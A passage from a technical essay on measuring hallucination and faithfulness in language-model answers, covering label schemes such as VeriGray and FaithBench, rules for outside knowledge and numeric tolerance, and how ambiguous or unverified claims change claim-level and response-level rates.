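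The label comes from Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, who had three annotators compare 320 claims with search results. The annotators found 176 claims supported, nine contradicted and 135 inconclusive. In 128 of the inconclusive cases, the results neither supported nor contradicted some part of the claim, and in the other seven they conflicted. Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues then merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into a single unsupported category, which simplified automatic scoring but no longer recorded the seven conflicts separately.

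Better instructions help only if there is a matching label. The judge prompt in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, includes the useful warning "Failed acquisition is not contradiction". But it uses one status, "insufficient material", both for pages that would not load and for pages that loaded but didn't address the claim.

### VeriGray: measuring the middle ground

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, measured how often statements fall between clear support and clear error. They built VeriGray, a set of 412 model-written summaries in which each of the 2,044 sentences has a label. The source documents came from FaithBench, an earlier benchmark that also has categories for debatable cases but defines them more loosely.

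In the definitions below, $D$ is the source document, $s$ is a sentence in the summary, and $E$ is outside knowledge about the world. $D \vDash s$ means the document logically implies the sentence, $\neg s$ means the sentence is false, and $D \cup E$ is the document together with outside knowledge. $E$ excludes knowledge of language, because reading any document requires it. The definitions assume that $D$ and $E$ do not contradict each other.

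| Class | Definition | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | $D \vDash s$, and $D$ contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in $s$ | 63% |
| Implicitly-Supported | $D \vDash s$, but $s$ is not Explicitly-Supported | 13% |
| Contradicting | $D \vDash \neg s$ | About 3% |
| Fabricated | $D \nvDash s$, $D \nvDash \neg s$ and $D \cup E \nvDash s$ | 11% |
| Out-Dependent | $D \nvDash s$, but $D \cup E \vDash s$ | 8% |
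| Ambiguous | Different readings of $s$ or $D$ put $s$ in different classes | Under 1% |
| No-Fact | $s$ has no factual content | The remainder |

Overall, 76% of the sentences were faithful and 14% were unfaithful. Most of the others were Out-Dependent, meaning that a reader needs outside knowledge to see the support. For example, one document says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and the summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. The summary sentence looks obviously faithful to golf fans, who know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, but other readers may not see the connection.

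An Ambiguous sentence has more than one reading. In one document, Turkey insists that a Russian jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", while the summary refers to Syrian airspace. Ding and colleagues label the summary sentence Contradicting if "its" means Turkey's, and Explicitly-Supported if it means Syria's. The first reading seems much more natural, so a stricter evaluator might call the sentence contradicted.

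Two graduate students labeled the sentences. They could label a sentence Out-Dependent only if they cited a reliable web page that supplied the missing fact. Five language models also judged the sentences outside the two middle classes, and the students reviewed any disagreement. The process was careful, but two people with similar training may share the same background knowledge and miss cases that would puzzle someone else.

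About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, and an especially large share, 15%, were Out-Dependent or Ambiguous. Its error rate would be about 6% or about 21%, depending on whether an evaluator counted the second group as errors. Among the other models, the unfaithful share ranged from 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 29% for Qwen3-8B.

These shares may not hold for retrieval-augmented answers. The models were told to summarize one passage and stick to it, and they may use more outside knowledge when answering a question about several documents. Each label also applies to a whole sentence, so one outside fact can put several supported claims in the Out-Dependent class. The proportion of individual claims that need outside knowledge could well be below 8%.

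As automatic judges, all the large models tested with the VeriGray definitions missed many Out-Dependent and Ambiguous sentences, though the Ambiguous result rests on about 20 examples at most. They mostly labeled Out-Dependent sentences as faithful, perhaps because they didn't detect that they were using their own knowledge. Even on the clearly faithful and unfaithful sentences, the best judge, GPT-5 with access to the web pages that the students had saved, found only 69.3% of the unfaithful ones, and only 66.1% of the sentences it flagged were unfaithful.

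An automatic faithfulness rate may therefore include many claims that the evidence doesn't support by itself. Giving GPT-5 the saved web pages made its Out-Dependent labels more precise, but it still missed about as many Out-Dependent sentences. The Explicitly-Supported label was more dependable. With the web pages, GPT-5 gave that label to more than 60% of sentences, and fewer than 4% of those were hallucinated. An evaluator could accept Explicitly-Supported labels after a spot check and have people read the rest.

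### A rule for outside knowledge

Without a clear rule, how much outside knowledge a judge may use depends on the prompt. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested judges on ambiguous examples from existing fact-checking datasets. Where the ambiguity came from outside knowledge, the model o1 accepted 84.4% of the statements when told to judge whether the document strongly implied them. It accepted 53.1% when told to use only information from the document and given nine worked examples.

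VeriGray's Out-Dependent class shows why the rule needs some care. If outside knowledge alone implies a sentence, then outside knowledge plus the document also implies it, so the class includes both the Nicklaus sentence, which interprets something in the document, and any true fact that a model adds from memory. A reader would probably accept the Nicklaus sentence as a fair summary, but could not trace the added fact to the document.

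A workable rule has three parts:

- The judge may always use knowledge of language, arithmetic and unit conversions.
- The evaluator may write a short list of background facts that help the judge interpret the evidence, and must fix it before the main count, use it for every system and publish it with the results. A claim that follows from the list alone is still unsupported.
- If a claim needs any other outside fact, the judge labels it hallucinated (unsupported) and notes the missing fact.

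The list for a golf website would include the meaning of the green jacket, so the Nicklaus claim would be faithful. If a list for general readers left that out, the claim would be hallucinated, with a note showing how little was missing. The claim from the first section that Einstein was born in Ulm is hallucinated with either list, because none of the evidence helps to establish it. Excluding claims that follow from the list alone also discourages padding.

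The main objection to counting every unsupported claim as hallucinated is that many of these claims are true. *AgenticFinBench* counts a claim as a hallucination only if the agent's record doesn't support it and outside evidence refutes it. If lack of support were enough, between 43% and 91% of the flagged claims would be "false alarms", since outside sources confirmed them. The choice of definition can greatly change how a system looks. With GPT-6 Astra, only 0.9% of answers contained a hallucination by the paper's definition, but 14.78% of claims were true without support in the record. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on one of the agent programs, 41.7% of answers contained a hallucination, and 1.48% of claims were true but unsupported.

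The narrower definition is more useful to an investor who only wants correct figures. But it requires the evaluator to look beyond the evidence to check unsupported claims, and the result partly measures truth. An evaluator with time to do this can report both faithfulness and truth by keeping the label "hallucinated (unsupported)" and recording separately that the claim is true, as with claim 8.

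People can at least apply the basic distinction between supported and unsupported claims. Financial experts reviewed 2,126 of the *AgenticFinBench* verdicts on whether the record supported a claim. The automatic auditor matched their final labels 92.3% of the time, about as often as two experts agreed with each other.

### Rounding and other numbers

Seo and colleagues identified 159 ambiguous examples among 1,749, or 9.1%. The true number could be higher because they read only the 344 examples that a set of models had flagged as suspicious. Incomplete or indirect evidence caused 37.7% of the ambiguities, unclear language 29.6%, outside knowledge 20.1% and numerical precision 10.1%.

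In one numerical example, the evidence gives 1,000.3 and the claim gives 1,000. A sensible rule is to round the figure in the evidence to the precision of the claim, which makes this claim faithful. The rule doesn't settle cases where the evidence gives 1,001 and the claim gives 1,000, because a reader can't tell whether the claim's zeros are exact. "About 1,000" would be faithful and "exactly 1,000" would be contradicted, but plain "1,000" is ambiguous unless the evaluator has set a tolerance.

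*ScientistOne* (2026), an automated research system, uses such a tolerance when it compares numbers in its papers with the experimental records. It also matches equivalent values written in different forms, such as a percentage and a fraction, or seconds and milliseconds. The right tolerance depends on the subject. Rounding a company's 1,001 employees to 1,000 doesn't mislead anyone, but rounding a 2.5 mg dose to 3 mg could be dangerous.

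The judge must also check the sign, the unit and the period. In an example from *AgenticFinBench*, an agent wrote that Pop Mart's share price had risen 16.6% since the start of the year, but the data it had retrieved contradicted this, implying a fall of about 17%. A check that compared only the sizes of the numbers could have accepted the claim. In an example of a date error from *Deep FinResearch Bench*, an agent wrote that a British regulator had closed its investigation of Amazon in February 2024, but the page it cited contradicted this, giving the date as 3 November.

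### Passages that conflict

The formal definitions in VeriGray don't work when the evidence contradicts itself. In standard logic, contradictory statements imply everything, so every claim would be both supported and contradicted. Ding and colleagues avoided the problem by removing self-contradictory documents. Retrieval systems can't rely on that fix, because they may return documents that conflict with each other, such as last year's policy and this year's.

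If one passage supports a claim and another contradicts it, the claim is ambiguous by default. An evaluator can settle many conflicts in advance by ranking the sources, for example by giving the current policy priority over older versions. The auditor in *AgenticFinBench* similarly gives priority to official documents and primary data.

The judge should first check whether the passages conflict. A policy that allowed 12 weeks of leave in 2023 doesn't contradict one that allows 16 weeks now, and rules for two countries can both be correct. The label also depends on how the claim is worded. "The 2023 policy allowed 12 weeks" needs support only from the 2023 policy, and a claim that two documents disagree is faithful if they do.

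### Claims with unclear references

A judge has nothing definite to check in a claim such as "This is not considered overpopulation", which comes from the datasets that Seo and colleagues collected. They removed about 42% of the examples at the start because a model found the statements ambiguous or impossible to verify without more context. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses a similar filter to reject claims that refer to something like "the war" without specifying which one.

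In a faithfulness evaluation, the judge should instead send such claims back to the extractor for repair from the original answer.

If the answer itself is unclear, the judge should try each reasonable meaning. Suppose an answer about interns and agency workers includes the claim "they qualify after one year". If the evidence supports the claim for both groups, the claim is faithful despite the vague pronoun. If it supports the claim for only one group, the claim is ambiguous.

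### Claims with partial support

Some schemes have a separate label for partial support. In *CompareDR*, for example, a claim gets this label when a source supports only one of its components. The four-label procedure has no such label, so the extractor should split the claim and let the judge label each part. "Staff must apply in writing within six months" would become a faithful claim that staff must apply in writing and an unsupported claim that they must apply within six months.

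If splitting a claim would change its meaning, or if the evaluator has fixed the size of the claims, the whole claim has to meet the standard. It is contradicted if any part is contradicted, and unsupported if no part is contradicted but at least one is unsupported.

Partial support is difficult to judge. *LatentAudit* (Yu, Xing and Han, 2026) tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity to spot unfaithful answers. In a test with Llama-3 on questions that require several facts, the detector ranked contradicted answers as more suspicious than faithful ones 99% of the time, but partially supported answers only 86% of the time. In *Peerify*, the automatic labels matched the human ones exactly for 90.3% of 300 claims, and for 97.0% when labels were allowed to differ by one step, such as partial instead of full support.

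A strict rule can also conflict with how people normally read. When Schopf and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to split claims into parts before judging them, its F1 score fell from 0.49 to 0.44. The model rejected claims because of one missing detail, while the experts had apparently accepted claims that agreed with the source overall. Human judges therefore need the same written rule as the model, preferably with examples. Otherwise, the evaluator may mistake a difference in standards for an error by the automatic judge.

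Overstatement is an easily missed form of partial support. The VeriGray judge prompt allows a sentence to be weaker or less certain than the document, but not stronger. If the policy allows leave in two blocks, "some staff may be able to split their leave" is faithful, but "most staff split their leave" is not. Ding and colleagues would treat the second statement as fabricated, while one of Schopf and colleagues' prompts counts overstatement as contradiction. Both fabrication and contradiction are labelled hallucinated under the four labels.

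## Counting the ambiguous and unverified claims

The parental leave answer in the previous section has ten claims: six faithful, two hallucinated, one ambiguous and one unverified. To report a single percentage, an evaluator has to decide how to count the last two. The answer is 60% faithful if both count as unfaithful, 75% if both are excluded, and 80% if both count as faithful.

### Four conventions

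Let $F$, $H$, $A$ and $U$ be the numbers of faithful, hallucinated, ambiguous and unverified claims, and let $N$ be their sum. We call the $A + U$ claims without a definite label undecided.

| What happens to undecided claims | Faithful share | Ten-claim answer | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| They count as hallucinated | $F/N$ | 60% | None of them is faithful. |
| They are dropped | $F/(F+H)$ | 75% | They are faithful as often as the decided claims. |
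| They count as faithful | $(F+A+U)/N$ | 80% | All of them are faithful. |
| They are reported separately | $F/N$ to $(F+A+U)/N$ | 60% to 80% | Nothing |

To see where the range in the last row comes from, suppose someone eventually settled every undecided claim and $x$ of them turned out to be faithful. The faithful share would then be $(F+x)/N$. Since $x$ can't be less than 0 or more than $A+U$,

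$$\frac{F}{N} \;\le\; \frac{F+x}{N} \;\le\; \frac{F+A+U}{N}$$

The hallucinated share is bounded in the same way, between $H/N$ and $(H+A+U)/N$, or 20% and 40% for this answer. Statisticians call this partial identification because the data narrow a quantity to a range without fixing its value. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) applies it to panels of model judges and cites 1995 work by Horowitz and Manski as a classic source of such bounds.

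Dropping the undecided claims amounts to guessing $x$ by assuming that they are faithful at the same rate as the decided ones. In the ten-claim answer, 75% of the decided claims are faithful. Applying that rate to the two undecided claims gives $x = 1.5$ and a share of 7.5/10, which is again 75%. The result always falls within the bounds, but where it falls depends entirely on the guess. Giving each undecided claim half a point yields 70%, the midpoint of the range, but is no better justified.

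Coverage is the share of claims that received a definite label:

$$C = \frac{F+H}{N}$$

It is 80% here. The width of the range is $(A+U)/N$, or $1 - C$, so every point of lost coverage adds a point of uncertainty. (This is separate from the coverage test for extractors described earlier. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ResearcherBench*, use the word in yet another sense, for how much of a research report has citations.)

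Coverage matters because a judge can improve the rate on decided claims by deciding fewer of them. Ding and colleagues show the same trade-off by varying how much support an automatic judge requires to accept a sentence. A stricter threshold reduces the share of accepted sentences that are hallucinated, but the judge also accepts fewer sentences. Readers can't see this trade-off when an evaluator drops undecided claims and doesn't publish coverage.

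The bounds cover every possible outcome for the undecided claims, but they are not a confidence interval. They leave out the uncertainty from sampling and from the judge's errors on the other claims.

### How the convention can change the winner

Suppose an evaluator checks 100 claims from each of two systems. System X has 90 faithful claims and 10 hallucinated ones. System Y has 70 faithful, 5 hallucinated, 5 ambiguous and 20 unverified.

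| What happens to undecided claims | System X | System Y | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| They count as hallucinated | 90% | 70% | X |
| They are dropped | 90% | 93% | Y |
| They count as faithful | 90% | 95% | Y |
| They are reported separately | 90%, with 100% coverage | 70% to 95%, with 75% coverage | Unknown |

System Y has half as many known errors as System X, but 20 fewer confirmed claims. To match System X's confirmed total, it needs 20 of its 25 undecided claims to be faithful. It may well reach that number, since 93% of its decided claims are faithful. It would fall short if, for example, six of the unverified claims cited pages that the system had invented.

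Dropping undecided claims also rewards systems for being hard to check. Suppose a system makes 80 faithful claims and 20 hallucinated ones, for a score of 80%. If ten of the hallucinated claims cited pages that the judge couldn't open, they would count as unverified and the score would rise to 80/90, or 89%, even though the answers would be just as wrong.

The two extreme conventions are reasonable if the evaluator describes the results as limits. For example, the evaluator can accurately say that the judge confirmed at least 70% of System Y's claims, which may be all a cautious buyer needs. It would be wrong to say that System Y hallucinates 30% of its claims, because the judge found only five hallucinated claims in 100.

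### FaithBench: four rates from one set of labels

Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, provide real labels that show how much the convention matters. They collected summaries of 75 passages by ten language models, 750 summaries in all, and had people mark every part that seemed to depart from the passage. Besides "consistent", there are three labels:

- **Unwanted:** a clear hallucination that the passage contradicts, or that neither the passage nor general knowledge supports.
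- **Benign:** a clear hallucination, but one that a reader would accept because world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports it.
- **Questionable:** not clearly a hallucination, so that the label may depend on who is asked.

Bao and colleagues selected unusually hard summaries. They ran five automatic detectors on summaries from a public leaderboard and kept passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. The rates below are therefore much too high to describe ordinary summaries. They are also shares of whole summaries rather than of claims, though they are calculated the same way.

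In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) gave each summary the most severe label that a majority of its annotators supported. This produced 396 unwanted, 67 questionable, 84 benign and 203 consistent summaries. One can calculate at least four hallucination rates from these counts.

| What counts as hallucinated | Summaries | Rate |
|---|---|---|
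| Unwanted | 396 of 750 | 52.8% |
| Unwanted and questionable | 463 of 750 | 61.7% |
| Unwanted, questionable and benign | 547 of 750 | 72.9% |
| Unwanted, after dropping questionable and benign | 396 of 599 | 66.1% |

The first and last rows both count only unwanted summaries as errors, but they differ by 13 points because the last row has a smaller denominator.

Researchers have used more than one of these groupings. To test detectors, Bao and colleagues grouped questionable summaries with unwanted ones and benign summaries with consistent ones. Tamber and colleagues excluded both questionable and benign summaries from their main test of an automatic judge. The judge's balanced accuracy was 84.0% in that test and 77.6% in a later comparison that counted both groups as hallucinated.

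Of the two middle labels, only "questionable" corresponds to "ambiguous". A benign hallucination is by definition clearly not in the passage, and the annotator adds only that it is harmless. Under the four labels it is hallucinated (unsupported), unless a background fact that the evaluator listed in advance links it to the passage. Counting all 84 benign summaries as hallucinated gives a range of 64.0% to 72.9%, with coverage of 91.1%.

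An evaluator who wants to measure truth should instead count benign additions as correct. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) reports that when a benchmark meant to measure truth takes its labels from a comparison with a reference text, many correct answers are marked as hallucinated because they contain extra detail. When the researchers removed such detail, the share of correct answers wrongly flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. They accept that faithfulness may be the right target for retrieval-augmented answers, but object to mixing it with truth.

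The choice also affects models differently. Bao and colleagues published rates for each model, using the worst label any annotator gave to any part of a summary. The last column below, calculated from their figures, excludes the middle labels.

| Model | Unwanted | Unwanted and questionable | All three labels | Unwanted, middle labels dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 53.3% | 66.7% | 54.5% |
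| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.0% | 53.3% | 61.3% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48.0% | 54.7% | 68.0% | 60.0% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 48.0% | 61.3% | 82.7% | 73.5% |

Claude-3.5-Sonnet ties for third of the ten models in the first column but comes seventh in the third, mostly because 21% of its summaries had a benign hallucination as their worst fault. Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B each had 36 unwanted summaries out of 75, but dropping the middle labels makes Claude look 13.5 points worse because it had 13 consistent summaries and Llama had 24. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo also swap places between the first column and the last two.

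The rule for combining annotators' labels makes a smaller difference. Averaged over all ten models, the worst-label rule gives 56.5% unwanted and the majority rule gives 52.8%. A single doubtful annotator can change a summary's label from consistent to questionable under the worst-label rule, but not under the majority rule.

### A finance test with two definitions

Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Pro Finance Suite*, trained five language models on financial text and tested how well three of them answered questions from retrieved documents. Their judge prompt has four labels: supported, contradicted, unsupported and ambiguous. It then asks the judge to calculate

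$$\text{support rate} = \frac{\text{supported}}{\text{all claims}}$$

which leaves ambiguous claims out of the numerator. But the faithfulness score in the published results is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{supported} + \text{ambiguous}}{\text{all claims}}$$

The first formula gives the lower bound and the second the upper bound. Neither is wrong, but someone who read only the prompt would misunderstand the published scores. The prompt also defines "ambiguous" as "unclear or partially supported", so a claim that is only partially supported gets full credit.

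There is no label for unverified claims. In the parental leave answer, the judge would probably call the claim about full pay unsupported, since it would find no matching evidence. The support rate would then be 60% and the faithfulness score 70%.

The published scores were 0.84 for the finance version of Llama 70B and 0.90 for the original model. Both are upper bounds on the support rate, so the order could change if the models' shares of ambiguous claims differed. For example, if 2% of the finance model's claims and 10% of the original's were ambiguous, the support rates would be 82% and 80%.

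Caillaut and colleagues give an example that a judge should have found ambiguous. The question asks for a company's net cash from operating activities in fiscal year 2023. The retrieved text has one row with two figures, $5,641 and $9,108, and no column headings to show which year each belongs to. The judge gave the finance model's answer of $5,641 a score of 0.20 and the original model's answer of $9,108 a score of 1.00.

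If the first column is 2023, the first answer is faithful and the second is contradicted. If it's the second column, the reverse is true. Both claims are therefore ambiguous, and each answer should have scored 0 on the support rate and 1 on the published formula. (The score of 0.20 is itself odd, because an answer with one claim can only score 0 or 1 on either formula. The prompt also requests a faithfulness grade from 1 to 5, and a grade of 1 divided by 5 would give 0.20.)

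An evaluator needs to know what a study means by "ambiguous" as well as how it counted ambiguous claims. In the judge prompt for *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), "ambiguous" means that the cited sources contradict each other, as when one supports a claim and another denies it. If a claim is more precise than its source, the label is "vague" instead. A 5% ambiguous rate from that prompt would therefore measure a different problem than a 5% rate from the finance prompt.

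### Why undecided claims are seldom a random sample

Dropping undecided claims can make the measured faithfulness rate too high or too low, because in practice these claims tend to differ from the rest.

Ambiguous claims are usually harder to label. A claim copied almost word for word from a passage is easy, while one that combines three passages or interprets a vague sentence is more likely to leave the judge unsure. Models also make more mistakes on such claims, or at least have more opportunity to, so dropping them probably makes a system look better than it is.

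With unverified claims, the direction depends on why the check failed. If a system invents web addresses, the claims that cite its dead links are more likely than average to be unsupported. But paywalled sources are often newspapers or scientific journals, and the claims that cite them may be sound. Naboulsi's rechecks of "unverifiable" citations, described in the previous section, showed how much this can vary. Of the citations the judge settled, half were real in one sample, but hardly any were in the other.

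The share of undecided cases also varies between systems. In FaithBench, 35% of Claude-3.5-Sonnet's summaries were questionable or benign, compared with 12% of Qwen2.5-7B's. Ding and colleagues likewise found the largest middle group in summaries by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. A capable model may add more background knowledge, which is harder to classify than an obvious mistake. Any single convention for counting undecided cases will therefore help some models more than others.

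Failed checks are a bigger problem for comparisons than for single rates. If they affect every system equally, the ranking may still be correct even though the rates are wrong. If they mostly affect one system, they can create a difference that isn't there. Naboulsi's judge began to search less thoroughly partway through the study, so he tested whether this had affected some experimental conditions more than others. An evaluator can do something similar by tabulating $A$ and $U$ for each system, subject and type of source before calculating any rates. If coverage differs greatly between two systems, comparing their scores on decided claims may be misleading.

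### When a second annotator helps

A second annotator helps most when the first may have missed something. In FaithBench, two or three people labeled each summary independently and then discussed their differences. First-round agreement was sometimes no better than chance. It rose considerably after discussion, even though annotators were encouraged to keep their labels if they felt confident, so much of the initial disagreement must have come from oversights. Bao and colleagues note that even experienced professionals miss hallucinations.

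Some disagreement remained after discussion. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.749 on summaries labeled consistent or unwanted. It was 0.582 when "questionable" was a separate label and benign summaries counted as consistent. Adding annotators would have given a more accurate picture of that disagreement, but probably would not have ended it.

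A claim can be ambiguous even when annotators agree on its label. Ding and colleagues' ambiguous example about the Russian jet came from FaithBench, where every annotator had labeled it "unwanted". Annotators can all choose the same reading without noticing the other.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates three reasons why people give different labels: they interpret the item differently, they make careless mistakes, or they see several reasonable labels and have to pick one. Ordinary annotation, which the paper calls forced choice, mixes these reasons together.

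Suppose 100 people label the claim that interns need one year's service to qualify for leave, and the form offers only "faithful" and "hallucinated". The labels could split 70 to 30 because everyone notices that the policy has two readings and 70 lean toward "faithful", or because 70 people notice only the reading that supports the claim and 30 notice only the other. In either case, a majority vote would record the claim as faithful and omit the ambiguity.

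Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking annotators to select every label they consider reasonable. All 100 people would select both labels in the first case, and each would select one in the second. An evaluator can also add an explicit "ambiguous" option and tell annotators to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. The choice of form matters in practice. When Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the model chosen by the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for multiple answers.

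A second automatic judge is cheaper, but it can leave the evaluator with a wide range for the share of unsupported claims. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) audits Reddit Answers, a tool that writes answers from Reddit users' comments. The researchers checked 2,000 claims with MiniCheck, a model built to check claims against documents, and with a general language model. MiniCheck flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported, and the language model flagged 11.0%. Both flagged the same 8.7%, and at least one flagged 31.1%.

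If the evaluator treats the 22.4% of claims on which the two judges disagreed as undecided, the hallucination rate lies between 8.7% and 31.1%. Dropping those claims would give a single figure of 11.2%, which doesn't reflect the disagreement. The true rate could even fall outside the 8.7% to 31.1% range, because both judges can be wrong about the same claim. The researchers therefore conclude that their measurements can't identify the true rate. They are more confident in the comparison between subjects, because finance had the highest rate under both judges, at 37.5% and 13.5%.

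Adding a third or fourth model won't necessarily solve this. The standard method for estimating judges' error rates without correct answers, which goes back to Dawid and Skene in 1979, usually assumes that the judges err independently. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* points out that without this assumption the data may give only a range. Language models trained on similar text may well make similar mistakes, so a unanimous panel is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

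### When a better source helps

Unverified claims need better access to the evidence, because adding annotators can't settle a claim whose source nobody can read. It helps to find these claims before judging begins. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) describes a test of research agents that first tries to open every cited link. A link scores 1 if the content is available and 0 if the page is missing, blocked or too slow to load. A language model compares the source with the claim only after this check.

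Keeping the link score separate stops access problems from being counted as hallucinations. Recording the reason for each failure would be even better, because the remedies differ. The evaluator can retry a page that loaded too slowly, get a subscription for one behind a paywall, and search web archives for a missing one, starting with the sources that affect the most claims. If 12 of the 20 unverified claims from System Y cited the same report, buying one copy could raise coverage from 75% to 87%.

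A better source can settle some ambiguous claims too. In the cash flow example, the full table would presumably show which column is 2023. But the evaluator should use it only if answers are being checked against the full document. If they are being checked against the retrieved passages, the label should stay "ambiguous", with a note that the retrieval system cut off the headings. The model never saw the headings either, so its claim was a guess.

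The same applies to the interns. If the personnel department confirms that they need a year's service, the claim is true, but the written policy is still unclear. The department should rewrite the policy, and the evaluator should keep the label for answers based on the old version.

### When to report a wider interval

Some claims will remain undecided because their wording allows two readings, because the source is gone, or because settling them would take too much work. The evaluator should then publish the range and the four counts so that readers can apply another convention.

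Further checking is worthwhile when it could change a decision. Suppose a hospital will adopt an assistant only if at least 90% of its claims are faithful. Settling the remaining claims could change the decision for System Y, whose range is 70% to 95%, but not for an assistant whose range is 92% to 96%.

Checking a random sample of the undecided claims can narrow a wide range with less work than checking them all. If an evaluation has 400 unverified claims, an evaluator might choose 50 at random and try hard to settle them, by buying articles or writing to publishers. If 30 of the 50 turn out to be faithful, about 60% of the 400 probably are too, give or take the sampling error. Choosing the 50 easiest to settle could bias the estimate, because those claims may be faithful more or less often than the rest.

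An evaluator can also narrow the range by stating an assumption. If the evaluator has good reason to think at least 60% of System Y's undecided claims are faithful, the lower bound rises from 70% to 85%. Readers who doubt the assumption can go back to the wider range, which they couldn't do if the assumption were built into a single score.

Sometimes the evaluator knows the direction of the error but not its size. Naboulsi's judge tended to miss real publications when it searched less thoroughly, so he describes the fabrication rates from that period as upper bounds.

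## Turning claim labels into rates for whole answers

Two evaluators can agree on the label of every claim and still publish very different hallucination rates, because they can average the labels in several ways. Suppose a system writes three answers and the judge labels every claim either faithful or hallucinated.

| Answer | Claims | Hallucinated claims | Hallucinated share |
|---|---|---|---|
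| A | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| B | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| C | 8 | 0 | 0% |

Two of the 20 claims (10%) are hallucinated. The average of the last column is 20%. Two of the three answers (67%) contain a hallucinated claim.

### Four summaries of the same labels

Let $n$ be the number of answers that contain claims. Answer $i$ has $m_i$ claims, of which $h_i$ are hallucinated. The pooled rate $P$ counts every claim equally, the per-answer mean $Q$ counts every answer equally, and the response-level rate $R$ is the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim:

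$$P = \frac{\sum_i h_i}{\sum_i m_i} \qquad Q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{h_i}{m_i} \qquad R = \frac{\text{number of answers with } h_i \ge 1}{n}$$

An evaluator can also publish the share of answers with no hallucinated claims, with one, with two, and so on. Here one answer has none and two have one each.

$P$ and $Q$ differ when an answer's hallucinated share is related to its length. If $r_i = h_i/m_i$ is the share in answer $i$ and $\bar{m}$ is the average number of claims per answer, then

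$$P = Q + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(m, r)}{\bar{m}}$$

The covariance is positive if longer answers tend to have higher hallucinated shares, and negative if shorter ones do. In the example, the answer with the highest hallucinated share is the shortest, so $P$ is lower than $Q$.

The response-level rate can't be calculated from $P$ or $Q$, but they do limit it. No answer's hallucinated share exceeds 100%, and clean answers have a share of zero, so $R$ is at least $Q$. Every hallucinated answer uses up at least one hallucinated claim, so $R$ is at most the average number of hallucinated claims per answer:

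$$Q \le R \le P\bar{m}$$

Claim-level and response-level rates can rank systems differently. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart that measures truth rather than faithfulness, gives both. o3 did slightly better than GPT-4o per claim, with 12.7% of claims incorrect against 12.9%. But 22.0% of o3's responses contained a major incorrect claim, against 20.6% of GPT-4o's. One likely reason is length, since o3 averaged 7.7 correct claims per response and GPT-4o 6.8. The response-level rate also counts only major errors, and a model could make fewer errors but more serious ones.

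Most response-level rates don't reflect how severe the hallucinations are. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which human annotators marked the hallucinated words, and counts an answer as hallucinated if it has any marked text. An answer with one subtle addition therefore counts the same as one that contradicts its sources throughout. Under this rule, 1,706 of 5,767 answers (29.6%) are hallucinated, and the rate ranges from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B.

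### Answers with undecided claims

An answer with ambiguous or unverified claims needs a rule of its own:

- The answer is clean if all its claims are faithful.
- It is hallucinated if at least one claim is hallucinated, whatever the other labels are.
- Otherwise it is undetermined.

The parental leave answer from the earlier sections is hallucinated because two of its claims are. Without those two, the answer would be undetermined, with six faithful claims and two undecided ones.

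The hallucinated share of answers then lies between the share known to be hallucinated and that share plus the undetermined answers. This range can be wide even when few claims are undecided. Suppose every answer has ten claims, 3% of claims are hallucinated, and the judge can't decide 5% of claims, with both kinds spread independently and at random. On average, 25% of answers would be known to be hallucinated, 44% known to be clean, and 31% undetermined. The range would be 25% to 56%, while the true figure would be 26%.

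Dropping the undetermined answers would give 36%, ten points too high, because one undecided claim removes an otherwise clean answer from the count but never removes an answer with a known hallucination. To narrow the range with less work, the evaluator can start with undetermined answers that have only one undecided claim. Settling the remaining claims in an answer already known to be hallucinated can't change the response-level rate, though it does improve the estimates of the claim-level rates.

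The shares of clean, hallucinated and undetermined answers must add up to 100%, so readers can check published figures by adding them. *Local Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Document QA* (Astrino, 2025) flagged an answer if any critical claim lacked support and defined success as one minus the hallucination rate. On one set of 500 questions, the hallucination rate was 0.8% and the success rate was 99.2%. On another, the rates were 6.2% and 96.8%, which add up to 103%, so at least one of them is wrong.

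### Eight legal systems

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) gives enough detail to compare all four summaries. It covers eight systems, each combining one of two retrievers with one of four language models: Llama3-8B, Mixtral-8x7B, GPT-4 or GPT-5. The retriever BM25 matches keywords, while E5 compares vectors that represent meaning.

The 317 questions come from ClaimRAG-LAW, a benchmark introduced in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026). The 149 English questions concern the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and the 168 French questions concern Luxembourg's civil code. GPT-4 wrote the questions and reference answers, and a legal expert reviewed them. For each question, a system retrieved ten passages of 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

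In the table, figures in parentheses are "strict" rates, which Das and colleagues define as counting only contradicted claims.

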